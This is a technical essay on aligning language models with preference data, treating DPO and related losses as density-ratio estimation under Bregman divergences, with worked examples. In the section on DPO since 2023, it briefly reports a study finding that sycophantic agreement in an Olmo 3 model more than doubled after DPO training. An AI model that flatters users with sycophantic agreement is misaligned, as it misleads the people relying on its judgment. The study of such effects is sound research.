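# Preference learning as density-ratio estimation: Bregman divergence objectives for aligning language models

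## Preference optimization and density ratios: the background

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response a person or a judge model preferred. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, places preference tuning after pretraining on a very large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and before reinforcement learning.

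Preference optimization is also a form of density-ratio estimation, a problem statisticians know well. The ratio is the probability of a response under one distribution divided by its probability under another. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), amounts to estimating such ratios by logistic regression, so other density-ratio estimators could also supply the training loss.

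### Policies, pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each token a probability that depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Researchers call the model a policy, written π. Preference training usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned model. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, so π and π_ref are identical when training begins.

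People disagree about which of two responses is better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of summary comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. So it makes sense to assign a probability to "A beats B" and treat each label as a random draw with that probability.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, derives these probabilities from hidden scores. Each response y has a reward r(y), and

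P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. The preference odds, P(A beats B) divided by P(B beats A), are exp(r(A) − r(B)). Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. The model does restrict what preferences can look like. If A beats B at odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A has to beat C at 8 to 1, and circular preferences are impossible.

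For example, suppose a prompt has exactly two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Annotators compare A with B many times and prefer A in 80% of the comparisons. The preference odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the reward gap is log 4, about 1.39 (all logarithms here are natural).

### Reward minus a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the recipe that DPO set out to simplify, has two steps. First, developers fit a reward model to the pairs by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Then they use reinforcement learning to move the policy toward responses that score well. A reward model is only trustworthy on text resembling its training data, so the second step includes a charge for leaving the reference policy:

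maximize E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence here is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

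This problem has an exact solution. Combining the two terms turns the objective into −β times the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The denominator inside the logarithm is nearly a probability distribution, except that it sums to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z gives

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the optimal policy: the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of reward over β.

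If r(A) = log 4, r(B) = 0 and β = 1 in the example, the weights are 0.5 × 4 = 2 for A and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for B. Dividing by their sum gives the optimal policy, (0.8, 0.2), which has an objective of 0.92. A 50/50 policy has an objective of 0.69. A policy that always answers A also has 0.69, because the penalty subtracts half of its reward of 1.39.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) show in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* that the optimal policy's odds between two responses equal the reference odds times the 1/β power of the preference odds. With β = 0.1, the odds in the example are 4 to the power 10, or 1,048,576 to 1, so the policy practically never produces B, although a fifth of the judgments favored it. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO uses β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, which gives odds of 16 to 1 in the example.

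### The reward as a log density ratio, and the DPO loss

The formula for π_opt is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got around it by solving the formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log[π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Up to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt, the reward is β times a log density ratio. Bradley-Terry uses only reward differences, so the constant cancels:

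P(A beats B) = σ(β log[π_opt(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π_opt(B)/π_ref(B)]).

Neither Z nor a separate reward model remains. Now put the policy in training in place of π_opt, and call the chosen response w and the rejected one l. The quantity inside σ is the reward margin:

m = β (log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]).

Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss, −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), averaged over the dataset. The model ratio, defined as R = exp(−m), is the model's estimate of the odds that the rejected response would beat the chosen one. In terms of R, the loss for each pair is log(1 + R).

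At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so m = 0, R = 1 and the loss is log 2. In the example, A wins 80% of the pairs and B wins 20%, and the average loss is lowest when A's margin over B is log 4 (about 1.39). On the pairs that A won, R is then 1/4, which is the odds of B beating A. These values are the same at any β, but two training runs with the same margins and different β can have very different policies. A margin of 1.39 corresponds to probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B at β = 1, and to odds of about a million to one in favor of A at β = 0.1.

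In the gradient of the loss, each pair pushes the log probability of its chosen response up and that of its rejected response down, with weight β σ(−m), so pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly count for more. At the optimum, the pairs that A won have weight 0.2β and make up 80% of the data, while those that B won have weight 0.8β and make up 20%, so the pushes cancel. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a baseline that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weighting. On summarization prompts, the resulting model produced strings of a single repeated word.

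That balance needs both kinds of label, but real datasets often contain only one label per pair. If A won that single comparison, the loss keeps falling as m grows without limit, so the 80% has to come from the model generalizing across similar prompts. The guarantee that the loss leads to π_opt also assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible policy, and a reference policy that gives every response some probability. Kim and colleagues change the loss because such conditions fail in practice, and when training stops short of the optimum, the shape of the loss affects where it stops.

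### DPO since 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

By 2025 and 2026, developers were using DPO as one of several training stages and adapting it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning. At that point, further imitation of a stronger model's reasoning made the Olmo model worse, but pairing the same responses with even worse ones still gave a useful signal. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach on a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks. A naive DPO run lowered benchmark accuracy, and the developers had to switch off the mechanisms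 that balance load between the experts. In pairs like these, a strong model wrote one response and a far weaker one wrote the other, so the winner is close to certain by construction and the picture of annotators splitting 80/20 fits less well.

Other teams train on fresh responses instead of a fixed dataset. *Ministral 3* (2026) samples two responses from the current policy, ranks them with a reward model, and reports that this online form of DPO works significantly better than the offline form. *Rufus-Air* (2026) replaces DPO with reinforcement learning against a reward model, also so that the training signal acts on the policy's own outputs. DPO can also have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled after the DPO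 stage.

### Odds within a pair, or a ratio for each response

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin m, which compares two density ratios. If A and B are the only possible responses, m determines their probabilities, since these must sum to 1. A real model can also produce other text. Suppose the policy in the example drifts to 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, with the remaining 0.5 on other strings to which the reference gives negligible probability. The odds between A and B are still 4 to 1, so the margin and the DPO loss for this pair are the same as at (0.8, 0.2). But A's density ratio to the reference has dropped from 1.6 to 0.8, so the preferred response is now less likely than before training.

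Kim and colleagues defend matching odds by pointing out that, in principle, the odds for all pairs together determine the whole distribution. A preference dataset has a handful of pairs per prompt, often just one, so I would not rely much on this argument in practice.

The alternative is to estimate each response's ratio separately, treating the dataset as two samples, with winners drawn from a chosen distribution and losers from a rejected distribution. Every comparison in the example shows A against B, so the chosen distribution is (0.8, 0.2) and the rejected distribution is (0.2, 0.8). The ratio of chosen to reference is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. In *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imitate the chosen distribution. This distribution exists regardless of how the labels were produced, so their method does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption.

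| Distribution | A | B | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 16 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 1,048,576 |
| Chosen distribution | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Rejected distribution | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The chosen distribution equals the optimal policy at β = 1 but is far from it at β = 0.1, so the two approaches can have different targets as well as different losses. The match at β = 1 also depends partly on how the responses are paired. If annotators instead received two independent draws from the reference policy, they would see the same response twice in half of the comparisons, and the chosen distribution would be (0.65, 0.35). Either kind of ratio can be the target of a Bregman divergence, a measure of error built from a convex function.

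### Datasets and benchmarks

Two of the standard datasets, Anthropic-HH and TL;DR, contain human judgments. Anthropic-HH ("helpful and harmless") comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). At each turn of a conversation with an AI assistant, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior. TL;DR, from Stiennon and colleagues, contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

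In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. For each of 63,967 instructions, they collected four responses from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common pairwise version, which takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected, for about 61,000 training pairs.

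AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with baseline responses from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and the win rate is how often it prefers the evaluated model's response. The judge favors long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's own win rate rose from 22.9% when it was asked to be brief to 64.3% when it was asked for detail. To correct for this, the paper fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the same change in prompt raised the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

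*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. A judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4-0314, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. When a model is trained on UltraFeedback and evaluated on either of these tests, GPT-4-class models supply both the training labels and the grades, so part of any gain may come from matching those models' preferences more closely.

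## Estimating a density ratio by minimizing a Bregman divergence

Density-ratio estimation uses a set of samples from a numerator distribution p_nu and another from a denominator distribution p_de to estimate the true ratio r*(x) = p_nu(x)/p_de(x) at any point x, without a formula for either distribution. In the two-response example, the numerator is the chosen distribution (0.8, 0.2) and the denominator is the reference policy (0.5, 0.5), so the task is to recover the ratios 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B from samples of chosen and reference responses.

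Statisticians developed these methods for other purposes, including correcting for covariate shift, in which a model is trained on inputs from one distribution and applied to inputs from another. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) corrects for the shift by weighting each training example by the ratio of the test density to the training density. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) also uses the ratio to find outliers, since it is near 1 for regular points and tends to be further from 1 for irregular ones.

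### Why dividing two density estimates works badly

A density ratio can be estimated by estimating both densities and dividing, but a small error in the denominator can cause a large error in the ratio. If the true denominator density at some point is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005, the ratio doubles. The denominator sample also has the fewest points where its density is small, so the estimate is worst where division magnifies errors most. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, consider the two-step method unreliable in high dimensions for this reason.

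It also solves a harder problem than necessary, because two densities contain more information than their ratio. Any structure common to both cancels, so many pairs of densities have the same ratio. *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing* (Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues, 2009) starts from Vapnik's principle, the advice to skip density estimation when the final task is easier.

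With language models, one of the two densities in the ratio can be computed directly, because anyone who has the reference policy can calculate its probability for a given response. The distribution behind the chosen responses is still known only through samples.

### How the unknown ratio drops out

Ordinary regression can't estimate the density ratio because the data points don't come with their true ratios. The method instead needs a measure of error that can be estimated from samples of the two distributions.

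Let h be a strictly convex, differentiable function, the generator function. At a single point, the Bregman divergence from the true ratio r* to an estimate r is

B_h(r* ‖ r) = h(r*) − h(r) − h'(r)(r* − r).

The expression h(r) + h'(r)(r* − r) is the height at r* of the tangent to h at r, so the divergence is the vertical gap at r* between h and this tangent. Because h is strictly convex, it lies above the tangent everywhere except at r, so the gap is zero when r = r* and positive otherwise.

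For example, take h(t) = t log t − t, and suppose the estimated ratio for A is 1.2 when the true ratio is 1.6. The curve has height −0.848 at 1.6. The tangent at 1.2 has slope log 1.2, or 0.182, and reaches −0.908 at 1.6. The divergence is the difference between these two heights, 0.060.

Now average the divergence over the denominator distribution and multiply out the last bracket:

E_de[B_h(r* ‖ r)] = E_de[h(r*)] − E_de[h(r)] − E_de[h'(r) r*] + E_de[h'(r) r].

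The unknown r* appears in two of these terms. E_de[h(r*)] does not depend on the estimate, so dropping it leaves the best estimate unchanged. In the other, E_de[h'(r) r*], the expectation is a sum over responses:

Σ p_de(x) · h'(r(x)) · p_nu(x)/p_de(x) = Σ p_nu(x) · h'(r(x)) = E_nu[h'(r)].

The denominator density cancels, which turns an average involving the unknown ratio into an average over the numerator distribution. What remains is

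E_de[h'(r) r − h(r)] − E_nu[h'(r)].

Both averages involve only the estimate r. The training loss replaces the first with a mean over the denominator sample and the second with a mean over the numerator sample. The derivation requires p_de to be positive wherever p_nu is, since otherwise the ratio is infinite.

Because the dropped constant is unknown, the loss can be used to rank two estimates but not to measure how far the better one is from the true ratio. Ranking is enough for cross-validation, so the same formula, computed on held-out samples, can also be used to choose a model's settings.

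With unlimited data and a model that can represent r*, every strictly convex h leads to the same answer. When data are limited or the model cannot fit the true ratio everywhere, some errors remain, and the choice of h determines which errors are penalized least.

### Least squares

The simplest generator is h(t) = (t − 1)²/2. Its Bregman divergence is half the squared error, (r* − r)²/2, and up to a constant the loss becomes

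½ E_de[r²] − E_nu[r].

This is least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), which Kanamori and colleagues introduced. Some papers write the generator as t²/2, including *One-step Diffusion Models with Bregman Density Ratio Matching* (2025), which applies the framework to image-style generative models. The two versions differ by a linear function of t, which doesn't change the divergence when added to h.

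Suppose the current estimates are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The first term of the loss is ½ × (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 0.52, and the second is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.12. Subtracting the second from the first gives a loss of −0.60. At the true ratios, the loss is −0.68. The gap of 0.08 equals the average half-squared error of the estimates, but we can compute the loss at the estimates without knowing the true ratios.

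Kanamori and colleagues write the ratio as a weighted sum of fixed functions, which makes the loss quadratic in the weights. If the weights may be negative, minimizing the loss only requires solving the linear system (H + λI)θ = g. Here θ holds the weights, H holds the averages of products of the functions under the denominator distribution, g holds the averages of the functions under the numerator distribution, and λ controls a penalty on large weights. With one function that is 1 for A and another that is 1 for B, H is diagonal with both entries 0.5, and g is (0.8, 0.2). The solution is (1.6, 0.4), the exact ratios, when λ = 0, and (1.33, 0.33) when λ = 0.1. This version, uLSIF, matched the accuracy of the best existing methods in the 2009 experiments and ran faster. Its drawback is that it can produce negative ratios, which the user has to round up to zero.

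*BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training for language models, credits LSIF to Huang and colleagues, but their method was kernel mean matching. The two methods are closely related, and Sugiyama and colleagues show that they have the same solution for one kind of kernel model.

### KL fitting

The KL importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), from the 2008 paper on covariate shift, starts from a different idea. If r is a good estimate, then r(x) p_de(x) should be close to p_nu(x), so choose r to minimize the KL divergence from p_nu to that product. Only one term of the divergence depends on r, and the problem becomes

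maximize E_nu[log r], subject to E_de[r] = 1 and r ≥ 0.

The constraint keeps the product a probability distribution. Without it, doubling r everywhere would always improve the score.

The Bregman version uses h(t) = t log t − t, whose derivative is log t. The general formula gives

E_de[r] − E_nu[log r],

the unconstrained form, or UKL. Its first term replaces the constraint by making large ratios expensive. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, reached the same loss from another direction. They wanted to estimate the KL divergence itself, and showed that for any positive function r,

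KL(p_nu ‖ p_de) ≥ E_nu[log r] − E_de[r] + 1,

with equality only at the true ratio. Minimizing the UKL loss therefore pushes this lower bound up as far as it will go. In the example, the estimates (1.2, 0.8) give a bound of 0.101, and the true ratios give 0.193, which is the actual KL divergence between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5).

Nguyen and colleagues also give conditions under which the estimate converges to the true ratio. The set of candidate functions must contain that ratio and must not be too large. Neural networks easily meet the first condition but have difficulty meeting the second.

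### Logistic regression

A third method trains a classifier. Label the numerator samples +1 and the denominator samples −1, pool them, and fit a model that predicts the label. By Bayes' theorem,

r*(x) = (n_de/n_nu) · P(+1 | x)/P(−1 | x),

where n_de and n_nu are the sample sizes. With equal samples in the example, A has a probability of 0.8/1.3, or 0.615, of coming from the numerator. The odds are 1.6, which is the ratio.

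The matching generator is h(t) = t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t). Its derivative is log(t/(1 + t)), and the loss is

E_de[log(1 + r)] + E_nu[log(1 + 1/r)].

Writing r as the exponential of a score gives the logistic loss, which DPO applies to the reward margin. Menon and Ong showed in 2016 that, like logistic regression, classifiers trained with other proper losses minimize a Bregman divergence between ratios. *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (2016) restates this result.

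If the classifier's model is correct, logistic regression has the smallest variance in large samples among a broad class of estimators. Sugiyama and colleagues report that it loses this advantage when the model is wrong, which they expect in practice, and that KL fitting is then preferable.

### Basu's power divergence

Least squares and KL fitting are two points on one scale. For α > 0, Basu's power divergence has the generator h(t) = (t^(1+α) − t)/α, and the loss is

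E_de[r^(1+α)] − (1 + 1/α) E_nu[r^α] + 1/α.

At α = 1 this is twice the LSIF loss, up to a constant. As α approaches zero, (r^α − 1)/α approaches log r, and the loss becomes UKL.

Sugiyama and colleagues introduced this family to ratio estimation to reduce the influence of outliers. When we set the derivative of the loss to zero, each sample's term has an extra factor of r^α compared with KL fitting, where r is the current estimated ratio at that sample. A sample with r = 0.1 has full weight under KL fitting, a tenth of that weight at α = 1, and a hundredth at α = 2.

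In their first simulation, the true ratio had a high peak and a lower one. As α rose from 0 to 3, the estimates fitted the high peak and increasingly ignored the low one. This counts as robustness only if the low peak is contamination rather than real. In a second simulation, they replaced up to 30% of one sample with outliers. KLIEP was more accurate than uLSIF when outliers were few, but its error grew quickly as they became common. The error of uLSIF grew slowly but varied much more from run to run, because down-weighting samples leaves fewer to learn from. How to choose α remained an open question. Sugiyama and colleagues suggest cross-validation with a fixed error measure, such as squared error, because losses at different values of α are not comparable.

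### Accuracy on large and small ratios

The second derivative of h explains these differences. For an estimate r below the true ratio r*, the Bregman divergence equals

∫ h''(c) (r* − c) dc, with c running from r to r*,

and the formula for an overestimate mirrors it. So h''(c) is the weight on errors made around the ratio value c. LSIF has a constant weight of 1. KL fitting has 1/c, and logistic regression has 1/(c(1 + c)), which falls faster still.

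Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, points out that none of the usual losses gives large ratios more weight than small ones, although large ratios matter most in many applications. In covariate shift, they mark the training examples that best represent the test data. Zellinger reverses the usual design process by choosing the weight first, integrating it twice to get h, and then deriving the classification loss. The paper proves that h and the mapping from the classifier's score to the ratio determine the loss, apart from terms that do not affect the fit. One of the new losses has the weight e^(2c). Others use powers of c and are rescaled versions of Basu's divergence with α of 1 or more.

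The table applies five generators to the estimates (1.2, 0.8) when the true ratios are (1.6, 0.4). Both estimates are off by 0.4.

| Loss | h(t) | Weight h''(c) | Divergence for A | Divergence for B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | 1/(c(1 + c)) | 0.026 | 0.075 | 74% |
| KLIEP and UKL | t log t − t | 1/c | 0.060 | 0.123 | 67% |
| LSIF | (t − 1)²/2 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 50% |
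| Basu, α = 2 | (t³ − t)/2 | 3c | 0.320 | 0.160 | 33% |
| Zellinger's exponential weight | e^(2t)/4 | e^(2c) | 1.173 | 0.309 | 21% |

Multiplying h by a constant rescales the whole row, so only the shares are comparable across rows. Under KL fitting, the error on the small ratio adds twice as much to the divergence as the equal error on the large one. With the exponential weight, it adds about a quarter as much.

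How each loss weights the errors also depends on which distribution is in the numerator. If the ratio is inverted, the true values become 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, the same estimates become 0.83 and 1.25, and the averages are taken over the chosen distribution. B's share of the total error then rises from 50% to 90% under LSIF. Under logistic regression it stays at 74%, because the loss treats the two samples symmetrically. Anyone who replaces logistic regression with another member of the family therefore also has to decide which distribution to put in the numerator.

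Zellinger's experiments support the theory, though the practical gains are modest. In a regression problem with a known answer, ratios estimated with the exponential loss led to a squared error below 0.040 on the numerator distribution, compared with more than 0.067 for logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on the denominator distribution, with an error of 0.778 compared with 0.798. Zellinger then used estimated ratios to select or combine neural networks for data that differed from their training data, on 484 tasks. The exponential loss was among the best methods in 56% of the comparisons, and LSIF came second with 23%. For combining networks that classify Amazon reviews, average accuracy was 78.9% with the exponential loss, 78.1% with LSIF and 77.4% with logistic regression. For selecting a single network, the methods' averages were within about half a point of each other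 on each of the three datasets.

The ratio estimators in the 484 tasks were all kernel models with a complexity penalty. The results may not carry over to large networks, which fail in ways that the choice of weight does not address. The amount of data the new losses need is still unknown.

### Losses that a flexible model can push down without limit

The derivation replaced two expectations with two sample means. This is harmless for A and B because both responses appear in both samples. But long responses almost never repeat, so a chosen response will hardly ever also be in the reference sample. A flexible model can then set r to zero on every denominator point and make it arbitrarily large on every numerator point. The LSIF loss, ½ E_de[r²] − E_nu[r], falls toward minus infinity, and the resulting values of r don't estimate the density ratio.

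Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, named this failure train-loss hacking. It affects every generator because h' is increasing, so the term −E_nu[h'(r)] falls as r grows on the numerator sample. The LSIF and UKL losses have no lower bound. The logistic loss is bounded below by zero, but it approaches zero only as r goes to infinity on the numerator sample, so minimizing it also pushes r toward infinity there. DPO has the same problem when each pair has a single label.

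Capping the model's output does not help, because the network then outputs the cap at every numerator point and zero at every denominator point. Since no probability exceeds 1, a policy's ratio to its reference is already capped at one over the reference probability, but that cap is 10⁵⁰ for a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰.

Kato and Teshima's solution assumes that the true ratio never exceeds some bound. Pick a constant C smaller than 1 divided by that bound. Then C p_nu(x) is below p_de(x) everywhere, so the quantity

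½ E_de[r²] − (C/2) E_nu[r²]

cannot be negative for the true distributions. If its sample version is negative, the model is exploiting the sample. Their corrected LSIF loss is

−E_nu[r − (C/2) r²] + max(0, ½ E_de[r²] − (C/2) E_nu[r²]).

When the second part is positive, the C terms cancel, leaving the ordinary loss. When it is zero, only the first part remains, which is lowest at r = 1/C, so increasing r beyond that point doesn't reduce the loss. In the example, the largest ratio is 1.6, so any C below 0.625 is valid.

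Kato and Teshima tested the correction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by training networks on one class of image and measuring how well they detected images from other classes. With airplanes as the normal class, the plain LSIF network scored 0.745 and the corrected one scored 0.934, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with vehicles as the normal class, a capped network also did worse than the corrected ones. On handwritten digits, the plain network already scored near 1, and the correction made no real difference.

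The results were weaker in a synthetic test, where the two distributions were bell curves one unit apart in a single coordinate, with 1,000 samples from each. In 50 dimensions, the plain network had a mean squared error of 8.7, kernel uLSIF had 1.79, and the corrected network had 1.61 at its best setting of the constant and 8.8 at its worst. The true ratio has a variance of e − 1, about 1.72, so an estimator that always output 1 would have an error of 1.72. The correction stopped the network from diverging, but the network recovered little of the true ratio.

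### Distributions too far apart to compare

Ratio estimation can also fail when the two distributions are too easy to tell apart. If they barely overlap, almost any boundary between them separates the samples, and many very different ratio estimates bring the loss close to its minimum. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem and finds that it typically appears when the KL divergence between the distributions exceeds about 20 nats.

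Their simplest demonstration compares two bell curves with the same center, one a million times narrower than the other. The model has the correct form and a single parameter. A grid search finds the exact minimum of the logistic loss, but with 10,000 samples from each curve, that minimum is far from the true parameter. The number of samples has to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly. The KL divergence between the curves is only about 13 nats, so the threshold of 20 is a rough guide at best.

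Long texts can easily reach such distances, since a difference of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 200-token response. A gap of this size is plausible in UltraFeedback, because its chosen responses come from many different models, some quite unlike the policy in training.

Rhodes and colleagues split the ratio into steps:

p_0/p_m = (p_0/p_1) × (p_1/p_2) × … × (p_(m−1)/p_m).

The telescoping method creates each intermediate dataset by blending pairs of samples from the two original datasets, trains a classifier to tell each dataset from the next, and multiplies the resulting ratios. On the two bell curves, it did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On correlated 320-dimensional data, it accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats, while a single classifier became badly inaccurate above 20 nats.

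For discrete data, the blend takes some coordinates from one sample and the rest from the other. Rhodes and colleagues consider the method promising for language, but it would join the opening of one response to the ending of another, so much of the classifiers' training data would be sentences that neither distribution would produce.

Starting from closer distributions can work as well as telescoping. In a test on images of digits, telescoping greatly improved a model whose denominator was a simple Gaussian, but hardly changed one whose denominator was a neural network already fitted to the digits. This is somewhat encouraging for preference learning, where the reference policy is a trained language model and so is much closer to the data than random noise.

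Other remedies change the classifier or the ratio. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses a classifier with more than two classes and describes earlier work that replaced the logistic loss with an exponential one. A relative density ratio puts a mixture of both distributions in the denominator, which keeps the ratio below a fixed bound however far apart the distributions are.

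## Bregman preference optimization: matching the odds within a pair

Kim and colleagues apply these estimators to preference pairs in Bregman preference optimization (BPO), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. The ratio BPO estimates is the odds that a pair's label would have been reversed. BPO can use any Bregman divergence where DPO uses logistic regression. It trains on the same data as DPO, needs no extra model, and in theory has the same optimal policy.

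### The optimal policy's odds

The first step is to describe the optimal policy without a reward model or the sum Z. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that w beats l is σ(m), where m is the reward margin of the optimal policy. Dividing P(l beats w) by P(w beats l) leaves exp(−m), so

P(l beats w) / P(w beats l) = {[π_opt(l)/π_ref(l)] / [π_opt(w)/π_ref(w)]}^β.

Taking the power 1/β of both sides and rearranging gives Proposition 1 of the paper:

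π_opt(w)/π_opt(l) = π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) × [P(w beats l)/P(l beats w)]^(1/β).

The first factor on the right comes from the reference policy, and the second depends only on how annotators label the pair. If the reference policy in the running example had favored B by 3 to 1, the optimal odds at β = 0.5 would be 16/3, or about 5.3 to 1, instead of 16 to 1.

The formula no longer contains a reward model, but the proof still assumes the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators have circular preferences, no policy can match the odds on every pair. Different divergences can then lead to different policies even with unlimited data.

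### From pair odds to a whole distribution

Matching odds is enough only if the odds determine the policy. For this, Kim and colleagues rely on a result about discrete data. Many image generators learn the gradient of the log density, but text has no such gradient because there is nothing between one string and the next. Meng, Ermon and colleagues (2022), in *Concrete Score Matching*, proposed a substitute, the concrete score. It assigns each item x some neighbors and records

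[p(neighbor) − p(x)] / p(x)

for each of them. This is the ratio of the two probabilities minus 1, so it contains the same information as the odds.

The items can be drawn as points, with a line between each pair of neighbors. Meng and colleagues prove that the concrete scores determine the whole distribution if the lines join all the points into one network. Multiplying the ratios along a path gives the ratio between any two items, and these ratios determine the probabilities because the probabilities must sum to 1. A star, in which one central item is linked to each of the others, is enough.

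Suppose the example had a third response, C. If A is four times as probable as B, and B twice as probable as C, the probabilities must be in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, or about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. If we knew only the 4 to 1 odds between A and B, C could have almost any probability.

Kim and colleagues assume full support, which makes the network connected. Full support means that for every prompt and every pair of responses, each label has a positive probability, and each response has a positive probability under both the reference policy and the optimal policy. They argue that Bradley-Terry never assigns a preference probability of exactly 0 or 1, and that developers often sample the responses from the reference policy. Language models normally give every string some probability, but it can be so small that the string never appears in any dataset.

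With one labeled pair per prompt, the data connect only two responses and leave an enormous number of others unconnected. One effect is that pairwise methods tend to lower the absolute probabilities of the example responses, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call likelihood underdetermination and link to models drifting from expected patterns. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used implementation, also warns that DPO typically widens the margin by making the rejected response less likely rather than the chosen one more likely. BPO does not address this problem, because its losses, like DPO's, depend only on the margin.

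### Reversing a pair to remove the unknown ratio

In BPO, the numerator and denominator are distributions over ordered pairs with the winner written first. The denominator is the distribution of the labeled data, which in the example contain (A, B) with probability 0.8 and (B, A) with probability 0.2. The numerator is the distribution we would get by reversing every label, so (A, B) has probability 0.2 and (B, A) has probability 0.8.

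The true ratio between them is the data ratio:

R_data(w, l) = P(l beats w) / P(w beats l).

It is 0.25 for (A, B) and 4 for (B, A). How often annotators see a particular pair of responses makes no difference, because that frequency cancels. The estimate is the model ratio,

R(w, l) = exp(−m) = {[π(l)/π_ref(l)] / [π(w)/π_ref(w)]}^β,

which takes only the log probabilities of the two responses under the two policies to compute.

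For any generator function h, the general formula for estimating a density ratio gives the loss

E_labeled[h'(R)R − h(R)] − E_reversed[h'(R)].

A preference dataset contains only labeled pairs, but reversing one produces a draw from the other distribution. Reversing the pair also changes the sign of the margin, which turns R into 1/R. Both averages can therefore run over the same dataset, and the loss for each pair is

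h'(R)R − h(R) − h'(1/R).

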